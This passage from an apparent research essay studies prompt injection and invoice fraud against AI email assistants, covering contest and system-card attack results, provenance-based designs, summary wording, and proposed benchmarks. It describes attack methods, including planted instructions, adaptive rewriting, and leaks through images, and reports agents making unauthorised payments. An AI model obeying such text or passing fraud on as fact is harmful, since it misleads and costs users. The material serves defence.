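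Prompt Shield did badly because many of the attacks looked like ordinary office mail. One successful email reads like a hurried note from a colleague about a message that should already have gone out. Legitimate emails often contain similar requests, so a classifier that uses only the wording has little evidence to tell them apart.

For the second phase, the organisers improved several of the defences and blocked close copies of earlier attacks. No submission got past the full combination of defences when the assistant ran on GPT-4o-mini. According to a leaderboard from that phase, three teams got past it when the assistant ran on Phi-3. The organisers changed many things at once, so it's unclear from the contest which change helped most. The second phase also dropped the two levels in which the assistant had to search the mailbox.

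The combined defence would hold back many honest emails in a real office. If it flags 10% of honest emails, it will hold back about 1,000 of every 10,000 emails received. If ten of those 10,000 contain a planted instruction and the defence catches all ten, only about one flag in a hundred will be correct. Abdelnabi and colleagues accept that a 10% false-alarm rate is too high for real use without further adjustment.

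The contest also tested only whether an attacker could make the assistant send an email, so a participant who only got it to write a false summary scored nothing. An attack on Ruth may need only a false summary, and misleading the reader was usually the easiest goal in Wu and colleagues' tests, so the contest probably understates the risk from false summaries.

### Training the model to ignore instructions

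Developers also train models to give less weight to instructions in emails and web pages than to those from the user. This seems to have worked very well on the usual tests, but models failed far more often when Abdelnabi and colleagues replayed attacks from their contest. Meta SecAlign, a model trained specifically against prompt injection, failed on fewer than 5% of attacks in older benchmarks and 32% of the replayed attacks. GPT-5 failed on at most 0.2% of attacks in older tests of agents and 22.8% of the replayed attacks.

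The older benchmarks reuse a few fixed templates, and a model can learn to resist those without learning to resist an attacker who keeps trying. Nobody had adapted the replayed attacks to the newer models, so a determined attacker might have done even better.

More recent training uses automated attackers. OpenAI's *GPT-Red* (2026) describes a model that the company trained to find weaknesses in its other models. OpenAI then trained GPT-6 Astra to resist the kind of attacks it found. In the safety tests reported in OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), Astra resisted 99.79% of the injections that GPT-Red placed in outside content, compared with 96.23% for the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol. Astra had trained against the same kind of attacker, so its figure probably overstates its resistance.

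An outside test gives a better idea of how well the defences hold. From its public contests, the security company Gray Swan has collected about 1,800 attacks designed to make agents leak data, destroy it or make payments. With 15 attempts at each scenario, the attacks had an estimated 8.5% chance of success against Astra and 27.0% against Sol. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 reports 1.0% on almost the same collection. Both cards appeared in early September 2026, and both companies have since released newer versions. Fable 5.2 came out on 9 November, according to Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026).

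Anthropic warns that fixed collections of attacks can give a false sense of security, so it also tested Fable 5.1 against Gray Swan's automated attacker. This attacker trains on the test scenarios and makes 200 attempts at each. People wrote the attacks for the web browsing test. The extra safeguards are "probes" that look for planted instructions in what the model reads. In the browsing test, a second classifier also blocked dangerous actions.

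| What the agent was doing | Successful attempts, no extra safeguards | Successful attempts, with safeguards | Scenarios broken at least once, with safeguards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Writing code | 56.9% | 12.8% | 36 of 40 |
| Operating a computer through its screen | 0.07% | 0.07% | 2 of 14 |
| Browsing the web | 2.6% | 0% | 0 of 110 |

The coding result is by far the worst, and it comes from a new, stronger version of the attacker. The probes blocked most attempts, but the attacker still succeeded at least once in 36 of the 40 scenarios. The perfect browsing result is less impressive than it looks, because the attackers developed those attacks against an older model and made only ten attempts per scenario.

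Anthropic argues that the coding test is much harsher than real life, because real attackers usually don't know the exact task and repeated attempts make them more likely to be noticed. This argument is fair for an attack on one company's private system. It is weaker for a popular inbox assistant, because a fraudster can practise on the same assistant, although not with the victim's own mail.

The coding result also shows a weakness that has little to do with training. When Fable 5.1's filters flag a request as possible hacking, they pass it to an older model, Claude Opus 4.8, as happened with about 64% of requests in the coding test. Without the probes, every successful attack was on Opus 4.8, which must have followed the planted instructions nearly nine times out of ten. Fable 5.1 followed none of them in the 2,826 requests it answered itself.

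Those 2,826 cases may have been easier, because the filter had removed the requests that looked most like hacking. Still, a product is only as resistant as the weakest model that might answer, and the reader often can't tell which model answered.

Models that operate a computer through its screen have quickly become better at resisting attacks. VentureBeat reported that in February 2026, a single attack attempt succeeded 17.8% of the time against Claude Opus 4.6 without safeguards, and within 200 attempts, the attacker succeeded in 78.6% of the scenarios. By September, the corresponding figures for Fable 5.1 were 0.07% and 14%. Since 78.6% equals 11 out of 14, the two tests may well have used the same 14 scenarios, but the attacker may have changed between tests.

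Better models also help attackers. *Scaling Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks with Agent Swarms* (2026), from a Google DeepMind team, found that more capable models can write more complex injections. It concludes that prompt injection is far from solved and that developers shouldn't rely on training alone.

None of these tests involved an ordinary inbox summary. They mostly measured whether an agent took a harmful action, but a model that never follows strangers' instructions can still treat their claims as true.

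### Checking the answer and limiting the action

Software can check the model's answer before the reader sees it. Gemini's check for suspicious links relies on Google Safe Browsing, a service that identifies dangerous websites. Google also stops Gemini from loading outside images, which closes the route that EchoLeak used to send data to an attacker.

These checks examine only the assistant's output, so they work whatever the planted instruction was. But a domain that a fraudster registered last week may not have a bad reputation yet, and Ruth's summary contains no link to remove.

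The most reliable way to limit an attack is to give the assistant fewer powers. If a summariser has no tool for making payments, an email cannot cause it to make one. An agent that needs such a tool can ask for permission before using it. OpenAI tested a written policy on when the model should stop and ask. The tests took place in simulated offices with ambiguous instructions and confusingly similar files and contacts. The table shows how often the agents made unauthorised transactions.

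| Model | Without the policy | With the policy |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 33.5% | 5.3% |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 24.6% | 4.6% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 38.0% | 7.4% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 6.8% | 4.3% |

The policy helped the older models most and brought all four to a similar level. But it only works if the model follows it, and in at least 4% of these cases the model made the transaction anyway. Software outside the model could refuse every payment that lacks an approval. The scenarios tested for mistakes in a confusing office, not for resistance to a fraudster who rewrites an email until it works.

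Even a perfect approval step won't stop the payment if Ruth relies on the bad summary and clicks yes.

### Fixing the plan before reading the mail

A more thorough defence is to design the system so that an email can't change what the agent does, even if the model treats all of it as true. One such design is CaMeL, from the 2025 paper *Defeating Prompt Injections by Design*. It resembles the fix for SQL injection through web forms, where the database receives the command separately from whatever a visitor types.

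Before any model reads the emails, the system turns the user's request into a short program that lists which tools to use, in what order, and where each value will come from. A model may then read the emails to extract a value such as an amount or a date, but it can't add a step to the program. Ordinary software runs the program and records where each value came from. Before a payment or another risky action, it checks that record against rules the developer or company has set.

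Suppose Ruth tells such an agent, "Pay Northgate's open invoice." The plan might be:

1. Find the open invoice from Northgate and read the amount.
2. Take the account number from Alder's supplier records.
3. Pay the amount to that account.

Even if the fraudster's email is in the inbox, the plan doesn't take account numbers from emails, so the £18,400 goes to Northgate's real account. A hidden instruction in the email, however well written, wouldn't change this because no step in the plan would act on it.

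Suppose Ruth has read the bad summary and says, "Pay the invoice using the new details Northgate sent." This time the plan has to take the account number from an email. The software records that the number came from northgate-timber-billing.example. If Alder's rule is that account numbers must come from its supplier records, the software blocks the payment. No wording in the email can change that, because the rule depends only on where the number came from.

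The protection depends on how strict the rule is. If Alder allowed account numbers from any email that appears to come from a supplier, the software would have to decide whether the sender was really Northgate, and the fraudster chose the domain to mislead it. A strict rule also blocks Northgate's genuine changes of bank details until someone updates the supplier records, which is a nuisance but happens rarely.

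Ruth can also defeat the design. *Adaptive Evaluation of Out-of-Band Defenses Against Prompt Injection in LLM Agents* (2026) sets out the assumptions that researchers usually make when they test defences outside the model. It treats what the user types as trustworthy but warns that this can be wrong. If Ruth copies the fraudster's account number from the email and types it in, the software records it as coming from her, the most trusted source.

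The record of where information came from can also disappear when the information moves between systems. *Adaptive Evaluation* counts email, stored memory and the output of other agents as untrusted. The AI receptionist's note should therefore stay marked as something a caller said, or another agent may later treat it as Alder's own information.

Fixing the plan in advance also makes an agent less flexible. It works for "pay the open invoice", where the steps are clear from the start, but not for "deal with whatever Tom needs today", where the steps depend on Tom's email. Letting the email decide the steps removes much of the protection.

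The larger limit is that this kind of design protects actions but doesn't stop the reader from being misled. *Adaptive Evaluation* lists the integrity of actions, such as payments and sent messages, and the confidentiality of data as what the defences should protect. It doesn't include the accuracy of what the reader is told. If Ruth asks only for a summary, the system can follow its plan to read the email, summarise it and display the result, and still tell her falsely that Northgate has changed banks. She can then log in to online banking and pay the fraudster herself.

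### Facts that the email can't supply

To find out whether the claim is true, the assistant needs information that the sender didn't write. For Ruth's email, it would help to check how old the domain is, whether Alder has dealt with the address before, and which account Northgate has used until now.

Google already uses Safe Browsing as an outside check, but it covers only links. There seem to be no published figures on how well the other three work inside an inbox assistant, so the case for them rests mainly on how hard they would be to get around.

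| Check | What it would find in Ruth's case | What the fraudster could do about it |
|---|---|---|
| Age of the domain | Someone registered it recently | Register a domain and wait, or buy an old one |
| Known contacts | Alder has never had an email from this address | Send harmless emails first, or break into Tom's account |
| Past bank details | The account holder is on none of Northgate's invoices | Open an account in Northgate's name or a very similar one |

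A fraudster can easily wait for a new domain to age, so checking the domain's age will mainly catch those who don't. Breaking into Tom's account is much harder than registering a domain, but it defeats the first two checks because the email then comes from an old domain and a contact of six years, though the bank details would still look wrong.

The last check needs some care. Simply reporting that the account number is new tells Ruth almost nothing, because the number is new in every genuine change of bank details as well. In terms of odds, the factor is

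P(new number | fraud) / P(new number | honest change) = 1 / 1 = 1,

so her estimate shouldn't move. The account holder's name is more informative. Suppose, purely for illustration, that 80% of fraudulent changes name an unrelated company and 4% of honest ones do, perhaps because the supplier has a new owner. An unrelated name then multiplies the odds of fraud by 20 and raises a 50% chance to about 95%.

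Software should run these checks because a model may guess the answers from the email, as one did about a domain's age in Litvak's tests. It also has to compare the email with records from before the fraudster's first message. If an agent has already copied the new account into Northgate's entry, the check will find a match.

A missing record isn't proof of fraud, since every honest new supplier starts without one. The checks also can't confirm a genuine request from Northgate if it has changed both its domain and its bank. But they are harder to get around than a filter that examines only the email, which a fraudster can beat by rewriting the message until a version gets through. Rewriting doesn't work against the checks because it can't add the new account holder's name to six years of Northgate's invoices.

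## What should an assistant say and do with a message it cannot verify?

An assistant should report the request as the sender's claim, add the results of any checks the mail software can run, and leave any payment to the reader. It often can't tell whether an email is fraudulent, but it can avoid making the email more believable and put the reasons for doubt where the reader will see them.

### A bad summary and a good one

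This has a drawback when an honest email looks much like the fraudster's. Suppose a larger group has bought Pellow Hardware, which sells Alder its hinges. Pellow's bookkeeper writes from the group's email address and asks Ruth to pay a £2,300 invoice into the group's bank account. Payment is due on Friday, the usual thirty days after delivery. The email gives the order number and invites Ruth to ring with questions.

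| | Fraudster's email | Pellow's email |
|---|---|---|
| Bad summary | Northgate Timber has changed banks. Pay the £18,400 invoice to the new account by Friday to avoid a delivery delay. | Pellow Hardware has new owners. Pay the £2,300 invoice to the new account by Friday. |
| Good summary: the sender's message | The sender says that Northgate Timber has changed banks, asks for £18,400 in a new account by Friday and threatens to delay the delivery. The sender also says not to phone. | The sender says that Pellow Hardware has new owners and asks for £2,300 in a new account by Friday, thirty days after delivery. The sender invites you to ring with questions. |
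| Good summary: the software's checks | First email from northgate-timber-billing.example. Northgate has always used northgate-timber.example. The new account is in another company's name. To check, ring Tom on the number in your contacts. | First email from pellow-group.example. Pellow has always used pellow.example. The new account is in another company's name. The order number matches yours. To check, ring Pellow on the number in your contacts. |

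The good summaries are about 60 words long, and the bad ones are 20 words or fewer. Sixty words is too long for a message list, but one line can give the main point: "New sender, writing as Northgate, wants £18,400 paid into another company's account." This line is 12 words, shorter than the bad summary, and it leaves out the deadline and the delivery but keeps the reasons for doubt.

Pellow's honest email gets the same two warnings as the fraudulent one. The order number, the normal due date and the invitation to ring all suggest it is genuine, but a fraudster who had seen one of Pellow's invoices could copy the number and date and add the invitation. Ruth therefore has to ring both suppliers, and she spends a few minutes on a false alarm when she calls Pellow.

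### Keeping the sender's words apart from the assistant's

The good summary attributes the claim to "the sender" because "Northgate says it has changed banks" would attribute it to the wrong company. But readers would soon stop noticing "the sender" if every summary used it. When Tom writes from his usual address about a routine matter, "Tom says the oak will arrive on Tuesday" is good enough.

The summary should also make clear who is asking for the money. "Pay the £18,400 invoice" sounds like advice from the assistant, whereas "asks for £18,400" attributes the request to the sender. The summary should present the delivery delay as a threat and include the request not to phone, because that request discourages the check most likely to expose the fraud.

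The assistant's security notices should appear in a separate place on the screen, because the false alerts in the attacks on Gemini and Copilot appeared inside the summary. The mail program, rather than the model, should write the results of its checks, in a style and position that the model's text can't imitate. If the model wrote them, an email that took control of the summary could add "Known contact, account verified". With a separate area, the provider can also tell customers that a real security notice never appears in a summary.

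A button that opens the original email belongs next to the summary, since Ruth can't tell from a wrong summary that it is wrong.

### Facts that readers can use

Showing Ruth the sender's real address helps only if she can understand it. Zheng and Becker (2023), in *Checking, nudging or scoring?*, watched 27 staff at their own institute work through simulated Outlook inboxes while thinking aloud. The staff believed they were trying out new email interfaces, and nobody mentioned phishing. They used an ordinary inbox first, then three with different security tools: a "check" button, a notice that a colleague had reported an email as suspicious, and an orange banner with a suspicion score.

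At first, the check button showed where links really led, details of the sender's name and address, and earlier emails from the same address. People didn't know how to interpret the technical details, even with explanations. They liked the list of earlier emails, which some of them already searched for by hand, so the final version kept only that list. The banner also did well, but mostly because of its colour, and few people read past its first line. Counting those who chose more than one tool, 17 people named the banner as most useful, 15 the check button and 5 the colleague's report.

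These results favour "First email from this address" over a bare domain name, because people need no technical knowledge to understand it. But people can draw opposite conclusions from the same fact. When a supposed professor wrote from a Gmail address, some participants who noticed this threw the email away, while others replied without suspicion. The assistant should therefore also suggest what to do, such as ringing Tom.

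Zheng and Becker describe a trade-off between pointing out signs of phishing and pointing out signs that an email is legitimate. They prefer the second because most emails are legitimate. This seems right for routine mail but risky for payments. One participant decided that an email was fine only because of past correspondence with the address. If a thief wrote from Tom's own account, "Six years of email from this address" would be true but would help the thief. Zheng and Becker acknowledge this risk. When an email gives new bank details, the assistant should recommend a phone call, however long the history.

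Their second trade-off is between teaching people technical details and supporting what people already do. The evidence for supporting what people already do is fairly good, but the study tested whether people found the tools usable, not whether they caught more phishing with them.

### Refusing to summarise, or summarising with a warning

An assistant that refused to summarise suspicious messages would prevent laundering, because it would restate nothing, but it would also not tell Ruth about the address and the account. She would open the email knowing only that something had triggered a refusal. Pellow's email would probably trigger one too, and after a few refusals she might get used to opening the original and paying.

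The *Model Spec* (2025), OpenAI's public description of how its models should behave, includes a similar case. A user pastes in an article about productivity and asks for an email summarising it. The article ends with a planted request to search the user's mail for social security numbers and forward them to a stranger. In OpenAI's model answer, the assistant writes the summary, points out the request and asks whether the user wants it carried out. For an email like Ruth's, a summary with a warning also seems better than a refusal, though no published experiment seems to have compared the two for fraud.

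Refusing to summarize an email makes more sense when software has found hidden instructions in it, because the sender may have dictated the summary. A fixed notice from the mail program would be safer: "This email contains hidden instructions for AI assistants, so there is no summary." Honest suppliers have little reason to hide such instructions, so withholding the summary should rarely inconvenience anyone.

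The notice should tell Ruth about the instructions in the email. In another of OpenAI's examples, a web page contains instructions for language models to add a link to their answer, and the correct response leaves the link out without mentioning the instructions. That may be fine for web browsing, where a warning about every such page would be tedious. In an email about money, however, an attempt to manipulate the assistant is strong evidence against the sender.

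### How often to warn

A warning is worthwhile if the losses it prevents outweigh the trouble it causes. Let p be the chance of fraud, L the loss if the fraud succeeds, s the share of readers whom the warning would stop, and c the cost of checking an honest request. The assistant should warn if

p × s × L > (1 − p) × c.

Suppose that a warning would stop half the readers and that a phone call costs £5 of Ruth's time. For the £18,400 invoice, the odds of fraud need to exceed

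5 / (0.5 × 18,400) ≈ 1 / 1,840.

A false change of meeting time would cost Alder £20, so the odds of fraud need to exceed 5 / (0.5 × 20), or 1 to 2, a one in three chance. An assistant should therefore warn about new bank details even when fraud is unlikely, and not warn about some far more suspicious emails that could do little harm.

This calculation treats s as fixed, but people who see many warnings tend to start ignoring them. If only 5% of readers still responded, the odds would have to be ten times higher to justify a warning about the invoice. More importantly, most readers would then ignore warnings about real fraud.

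Zheng and Becker's third trade-off, between productivity and security, is partly about this. When they showed the colleague's report as a pop-up, people often closed it at once. The suspicion score was popular, but unlike the name on an account, it gives the reader nothing to check. It failed with one participant of Chinese descent, who saw it on a real scam that claimed to come from a Chinese company. The participant blamed the score on algorithmic bias and forwarded the email to an assistant.

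Zheng and Becker suggest warning people when an email's purpose doesn't fit its sender, as with an urgent request from outside the organisation. At Alder, many ordinary invoices would get this warning. Under a narrower rule, the assistant would warn only when a message asks for money, passwords or a change of payment details and also involves a new contact or account. It could add a plain note to all other messages saying whether the contact is new.

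### Links and phone numbers

Google removes suspicious links from Gmail summaries, which protects readers but also hides evidence. Ruth would learn more if the assistant told her that the link leads to a site Northgate has never used. The assistant can protect and inform her by leaving out the working link and describing the problem in words. It could put the exact address in an optional panel for people who know how to read it, since most of Zheng and Becker's participants got little from such details.

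Phone numbers need similar treatment, because the false alert in Gemini relied on one. The summary should leave out a number that appears only in the message and offer the one in Ruth's contacts instead. This will sometimes be a nuisance, such as when a new customer asks for a call back and she has to open the email to find the number.

### Published rules on third-party content

According to *Emerging International Best Practices for AI Model Specs* (Kembery, Lambert and colleagues, 2026), developers around the world have begun to publish descriptions of how their models should behave, but there is little independent guidance on how to write them. The section on untrusted content in OpenAI's 2025 Model Spec gives quoted text, attachments and tool outputs no authority by default, so the model must treat any instructions in them as information.

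The model still has to judge which instructions to follow. OpenAI tells it to ignore those clearly unrelated to the task, follow those the user clearly intended if they carry little risk, and ask about any that could have serious side effects. Users can also implicitly give outside text some authority, which a fraudster posing as Tom could exploit.

This rule is mainly about instructions, so it wouldn't stop a model from repeating a false claim, and neither would the markers that developers put around an email. However, one of OpenAI's examples does cover a claim. The model should classify a comment promoting a cryptocurrency as spam, even though the comment includes an assurance to language models that it is "definitely not spam". Models should be equally sceptical of claims in a message about its sender's identity or bank account.

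OpenAI published a new version of its Model Spec on 29 October 2026. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, notes that the new version lists manipulation by third parties as one of three main sources of risk. Models should also be truthful about what they know and what they are uncertain about, according to Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026). By that standard, a model that has checked nothing shouldn't state as fact that Northgate has changed banks. But these are goals, and KIberblick's *OpenAIs Model Spec regelt jetzt das Erinnern* (2026) quotes OpenAI admitting that its models "do not yet fully reflect the Model Spec".

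### Replies and payments

An agent that replies to strangers can give away information even in a short answer. If the fraudster asks, "Has the £18,400 gone out yet?" and the agent answers "Not yet", it confirms that the invoice exists, that the amount is right and that there is still time to divert the payment. The agent should tell an unknown sender only that somebody will get back to them. Honest new customers will find this less helpful, but Ruth can add the details herself.

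A related principle in the October 2026 Model Spec, as KIberblick explains it, is that a fact appropriate in a private answer to the user may be out of place in an email. In OpenAI's example, a user has told the model that she is pregnant, and the model must not reveal this when it drafts a message to her colleagues. Software can enforce part of such a rule by controlling who receives mail. Considus' *Prompt injection, where each Proton Bridge MCP defence stops* (2026) describes how the company's own tool for connecting an AI model to a mailbox refuses some recipients depending on where their addresses appeared.

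To verify a request, the agent or the reader must use contact details that were on file before the message arrived. Some of Zheng and Becker's participants checked suspicious emails by replying and judging the answer, but a reply to Ruth's email would go to the fraudster. An agent could write to Tom's old address, which would expose a lookalike domain but not a thief who controls his account. A phone call to a known number covers both cases. Zheng and Becker recommend that employers tell staff to confirm urgent requests by phone or another channel, so that the call becomes routine and nobody feels they are accusing a supplier.

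The agent should ask before it does anything irreversible. TechRepublic's *OpenAI’s GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks* recommends requiring human approval before an agent makes payments, uses passwords or other credentials, exports data, changes access rights or performs destructive operations. Where possible, the agent can also choose a step that is easy to undo. In one of OpenAI's examples, a user asks for help clearing out old promotional emails, and the model offers to archive them instead of deleting them.

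Asking about everything would defeat the purpose. OpenAI warns that constant requests for confirmation "could habituate the user to automatically confirming all requests". According to KIberblick, OpenAI's October 2026 version gives the example of an agent that pays bills automatically but asks first if the bank details have changed. This example fits Alder almost exactly. Under this rule, Ruth would see no question about most invoices, one about Northgate's and one about Pellow's.

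Mowshowitz complains that many of the new examples have obvious answers and give little guidance on hard cases. The bank example seems to have this problem, because few people would object to the agent asking. Deciding what to include in the question is harder. If the agent asks, "Pay Northgate's invoice to its new account?", it repeats the fraudster's story as its own.

The payment software should write the question from the actual payment order: "Pay £18,400 into an account that Alder has never used and that is not in Northgate's name?" Ruth's approval should then apply only to that payment. Otherwise, a later email could change the account after she had agreed. *Keep untrusted content from authorizing agent actions* (alokrm, 2026) similarly recommends tying each approval to the exact action and destination, and keeping the record of that approval outside any text the model controls.

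Alder shouldn't rely on the model alone to keep asking. Mowshowitz points out that users can now override OpenAI's principle on controlling side effects. Ruth, tired of questions on a busy Friday, might tell the agent to pay everything due. If the payment software blocks payments to new accounts without a separate approval, the agent would still pay the usual suppliers but not the fraudster.

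## How can an assistant be tested for passing on fraud?

No one has yet run the most direct test, which would compare how well people spot fraud from an assistant's summaries and from the original emails. Most benchmarks score whether a model recognises an attack or carries out a harmful action. An assistant that only told Ruth "Northgate Timber has changed banks" would pass many of them because it took no action, but she might then pay the £18,400 herself.

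### Benchmarks that score verdicts and actions

*AgentDojo* (Debenedetti, Zhang and colleagues, 2024), the best-known test of prompt injection against agents, simulates office, chat, travel and banking software and includes 97 ordinary tasks for an agent, such as paying a bill. In 629 attack cases, something the agent reads contains an instruction to do something else, such as sending a security code to a stranger. Software then checks the simulated inbox or bank account to see whether the agent did the user's task, the attacker's or both. The researchers did not use a second model as the judge because an injection might fool that model too.

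In 2024, models completed fewer than 66% of the tasks even without an attack, and attacks on the best agents succeeded less than 25% of the time. More capable models tended to be easier to attack, probably because weaker ones often failed at the attacker's task as well.

Researchers were still using AgentDojo in September 2026, but its standard attacks have become too easy to stop. In *Indirect Prompt Injections*, Bhagwatkar, Kasa and colleagues (2025) used a model to remove suspicious instructions from the agent's tool outputs. With GPT-4o as the agent, the attack success rate fell from 58% to zero across the 949 cases that AgentDojo had by then. They concluded that the field needs stronger benchmarks and found bugs and flawed scoring in several existing ones. *The Landscape of Prompt Injection Threats in LLM Agents* (2026) similarly criticizes all five benchmarks it reviewed for relying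 on template attacks.

*Fraud-R1* (Yang, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) tests whether models recognise fraud that contains no planted instructions. It uses 2,141 fraudulent messages in English and Chinese, plus three increasingly persuasive versions of each written by a model, for a total of 8,564. The versions add credibility, then urgency, then emotional appeal. The model under test either gives advice about the message or plays the part of the recipient, and if it asks for more details, it receives the next version. That version is the same whatever the model asks, even if it asks which order an invoice is for.

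On Fraud-R1, Claude 3.5 Sonnet did well, but the other models' overall success rates ranged from 39% to 83%. Models did much worse when playing the recipient. The test has no honest messages, so a model that called everything fraud would get a perfect score.

AgentBait tests agents that work on web pages. In *When Bots Take the Bait*, Wu, Hong and colleagues (2026) combined five kinds of persuasion with four harmful goals to build 500 tasks, some of which involve answering email. They ran five agent programs on GPT-4o and searched each program's log for the harmful action, such as typing a card number into a form. The attacks succeeded 67.5% of the time on average.

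Agents refused in about 72% of the failed attacks. In the rest, they ran out of time, got stuck or clicked the wrong thing. A more competent agent might have completed those harmful actions, so a tester should count refusals separately from other failures.

The table compares these benchmarks with those from earlier sections.

| Benchmark | Task | Attacker | Outcome scored | Honest messages or tasks |
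|---|---|---|---|---|
| AgentDojo | Office, travel and banking tasks | Planted instructions; researchers can add new ones | State of the accounts afterwards | Yes |
| Fraud-R1 | Advise on a message or play its recipient | Fixed script of up to four rounds | Whether the model identifies the fraud | No |
| AgentBait | Tasks on web pages | Fixed kinds of persuasion | Actions in the log | Not among the 500 tasks |
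| PhishNChips | Follow or block a link | Fixed emails | Verdict | Yes |
| LLMail-Inject | Summarise mail or answer questions about it | People who adapt | Whether the assistant sends an email | In a separate check |
| SCAM | Office tasks | Fixed scenarios | Warnings, refusals and actions | No refusal rate given |
| AgentPhishing | Handle one email | A program that adapts | Chosen action and draft reply | Yes |
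| Test by Kanaan and colleagues | Act on a notice | Fixed notices | Commands to tools | Yes, in pairs |

SCAM comes closest to measuring what a user learns, because a model scores higher if it warns them. But the user is simulated, so the score doesn't show whether a real person would understand the warning or act on it.

### A test for summaries

The test proposed here would measure both the summary and its effect on readers. Nobody seems to have run the whole test, but researchers have tried most of its parts.

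Two studies have measured how summaries change what they summarise, though not for fraud. *How Much Content Do LLMs Generate That Induces Cognitive Bias in Users?* (Alessa, Lakshminarasimhan and colleagues, 2025) classified news interviews, product reviews and their summaries as positive, negative or neutral. The summary was classified differently from its source in about 22% of cases. *Frame In, Frame Out* (Pastorino and Moosavi, 2025) compared news summaries from 27 models and found that they often framed the story more than human-written summaries did. The MASK experiment on phone calls measured fraud detection from summaries, but the readers were models.

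The full test would have six steps:

1. Write pairs of emails, one fraudulent and one honest, about the same matter. Ruth's email could go with a genuine notice that Northgate has changed banks.
2. Before producing any summaries, label every cue and every claim by the sender.
3. Send the emails to a test mailbox and record exactly what the assistant displays, several times for each email, since its wording can vary.
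4. Have two people score each summary independently, using the labels.
5. Randomly assign readers to see the original emails, the summaries or both, with no reader seeing both emails from a pair.
6. Ask the readers what they would do with each email, and compare the groups.

Pairs matter because readers can otherwise tell phishing emails from honest ones by topic. In PiMRef's small user study, Liu and colleagues sensibly chose honest emails that sounded urgent, but these were all account-security notices, while the phishing emails were all invitations from conferences or journals. A volunteer who noticed this could have done well without checking any addresses.

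The public Nebulon emails from Winokur and colleagues would be a good start. Many come in matched pairs, with labels for six cues. Finance and supplier billing is the largest of the 17 themes, with eight phishing and eight honest emails. Testers would have to add labels for lookalike domains and for details that don't match the sender, because the dataset has no separate fields for these. They would also need to write some earlier correspondence to test any assistant that checks old mail.

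The emails may still be too regular. A simple classifier that used only the sender, subject and body sorted 96% of them correctly, while people sorted 82% correctly. An assistant could pick up the same regularities and do better on this test than on real mail.

### Scoring the summaries and the readers

The first measure is the share of cues that the summary keeps:

cues kept = labelled cues still recognisable in the summary / labelled cues in the email.

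Ruth's email has six cues. The bad summary kept half of one, the deadline, so it scores 0.5 / 6, or about 8%. The good summary kept the address, the account holder, the pressure to pay and the request not to phone, but not the link or the impersonal greeting, so it scores 4 / 6, or about 67%. Testers should also report the share kept for each kind of cue, because some cues matter more than others.

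The second measure is attribution:

claims attributed = claims the summary attributes to the sender / sender's claims the summary repeats.

The bad summary scores 0 out of 2 because it repeated two claims as facts, that Northgate had changed banks and that late payment would delay the delivery. The good summary scores 2 out of 2.

The third measure applies only to emails with planted instructions:

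injected summaries = summaries with a statement the attacker dictated / summaries of emails with planted instructions.

*Your Mailbox Is Mine* used a very similar measure, counting how often agents gave the reader the attacker's false answer. The denominator should exclude ordinary fraudulent emails like Ruth's, because counting them would make the assistant look more resistant than it is.

These counts don't measure how readers interpret a cue. In *Engineered Persuasion* (2026), people explained what made emails seem convincing or suspicious. Of the comments that counted urgency or pressure for or against an email, 52% counted it in the email's favour. A summary that keeps a deadline may therefore reassure about as many readers as it alarms.

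To measure the effect on readers, testers can use d′ ("d-prime"), a measure of sensitivity from signal detection theory:

d′ = z(hit rate) − z(false alarm rate).

The hit rate is the share of fraudulent emails that readers treat as suspicious, and the false alarm rate is the share of honest emails they treat as suspicious. The function z converts a share into a position on the standard bell curve, so z(0.5) is 0 and z(0.84) is about 1. If readers suspect honest and fraudulent emails equally often, their d′ is 0, however suspicious they are overall.

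*Quantifying Susceptibility to Spear Phishing in a High School Environment* (2020) applied signal detection theory to 57 students and staff. For the participants in the Nebulon study, the average rates give

d′ = z(0.747) − z(0.112) ≈ 0.67 + 1.22 ≈ 1.9.

They were reading original emails, so this is a rough baseline for the group that sees no summaries.

### An invented result

Suppose each group of readers judges 100 fraudulent and 100 honest emails, with these invented results. The last row is for a different assistant, which adds a warning to every email about money.

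| What readers saw | Fraudulent emails suspected | Honest emails suspected | d′ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original email | 75 | 10 | 1.96 |
| Summary | 40 | 10 | 1.03 |
| Summary, then original | 65 | 10 | 1.67 |
| Summary with a warning about money | 90 | 40 | 1.53 |

The change in sensitivity for the plain summary is

1.03 − 1.96 = −0.93.

Opening the original email restored most, but not all, of readers' lost ability to tell fraud from honest mail, as one might expect if the summary shapes their first impression. Readers using the assistant with warnings caught the most fraud, 90%, and its developer could truthfully advertise that figure. But they also suspected four times as many honest emails as readers who saw the originals, which made them worse at telling fraud from honest mail.

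The samples are too small to support all of these comparisons. With 100 judgements of each kind per group, a difference in d′ of up to about 0.6 could easily be due to chance, and only the drop of 0.93 is larger than that. In practice, testers would need even more judgements, because judgements from the same person are not independent.

That needn't cost much. Winokur and colleagues paid 30 people $12 each for about an hour's work, $360 in total, and got 4,380 usable judgements. Paying three groups of 30 readers at that rate would cost about $1,100.

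Asking readers how confident they are would also make the results easier to interpret. In the Nebulon study, average confidence was 80 out of 100 for correct answers and 70 for wrong ones, so people were fairly sure even when they were wrong. If summaries raised confidence without raising d′, that would be evidence of laundering. A fourth group could confirm it by reading the summary's words presented as an email from the sender.

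A test should also measure how many readers would pay without checking. If everyone at Alder phones the supplier about every change of bank details, their d′ for those emails is 0 because they treat honest and fraudulent changes alike, but no fraudster gets paid.

### Adaptive attackers and honest mail

A test with fixed emails mainly shows whether the assistant can handle those emails. Debenedetti and colleagues warned in 2024 that it is easy to build a defence that stops one particular attack and little else. They designed AgentDojo so that others could add attacks aimed at each new defence. Tan and colleagues later showed the same problem with phishing, using emails that a program had tuned against each agent.

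A tester could tune emails against a summariser in the same way. A program would rewrite Ruth's email, keep the request for £18,400, and select the versions whose summaries lose the most cues. This search needs no human readers until the end, because a model can estimate the share of cues each summary keeps. The readers who see originals must then get the rewritten emails too, or the comparison would mix up the harm done by the summary with the effect of better writing. The tester should also report the number of attempts, since an assistant that fails after three is much weaker than one that fails after 500.

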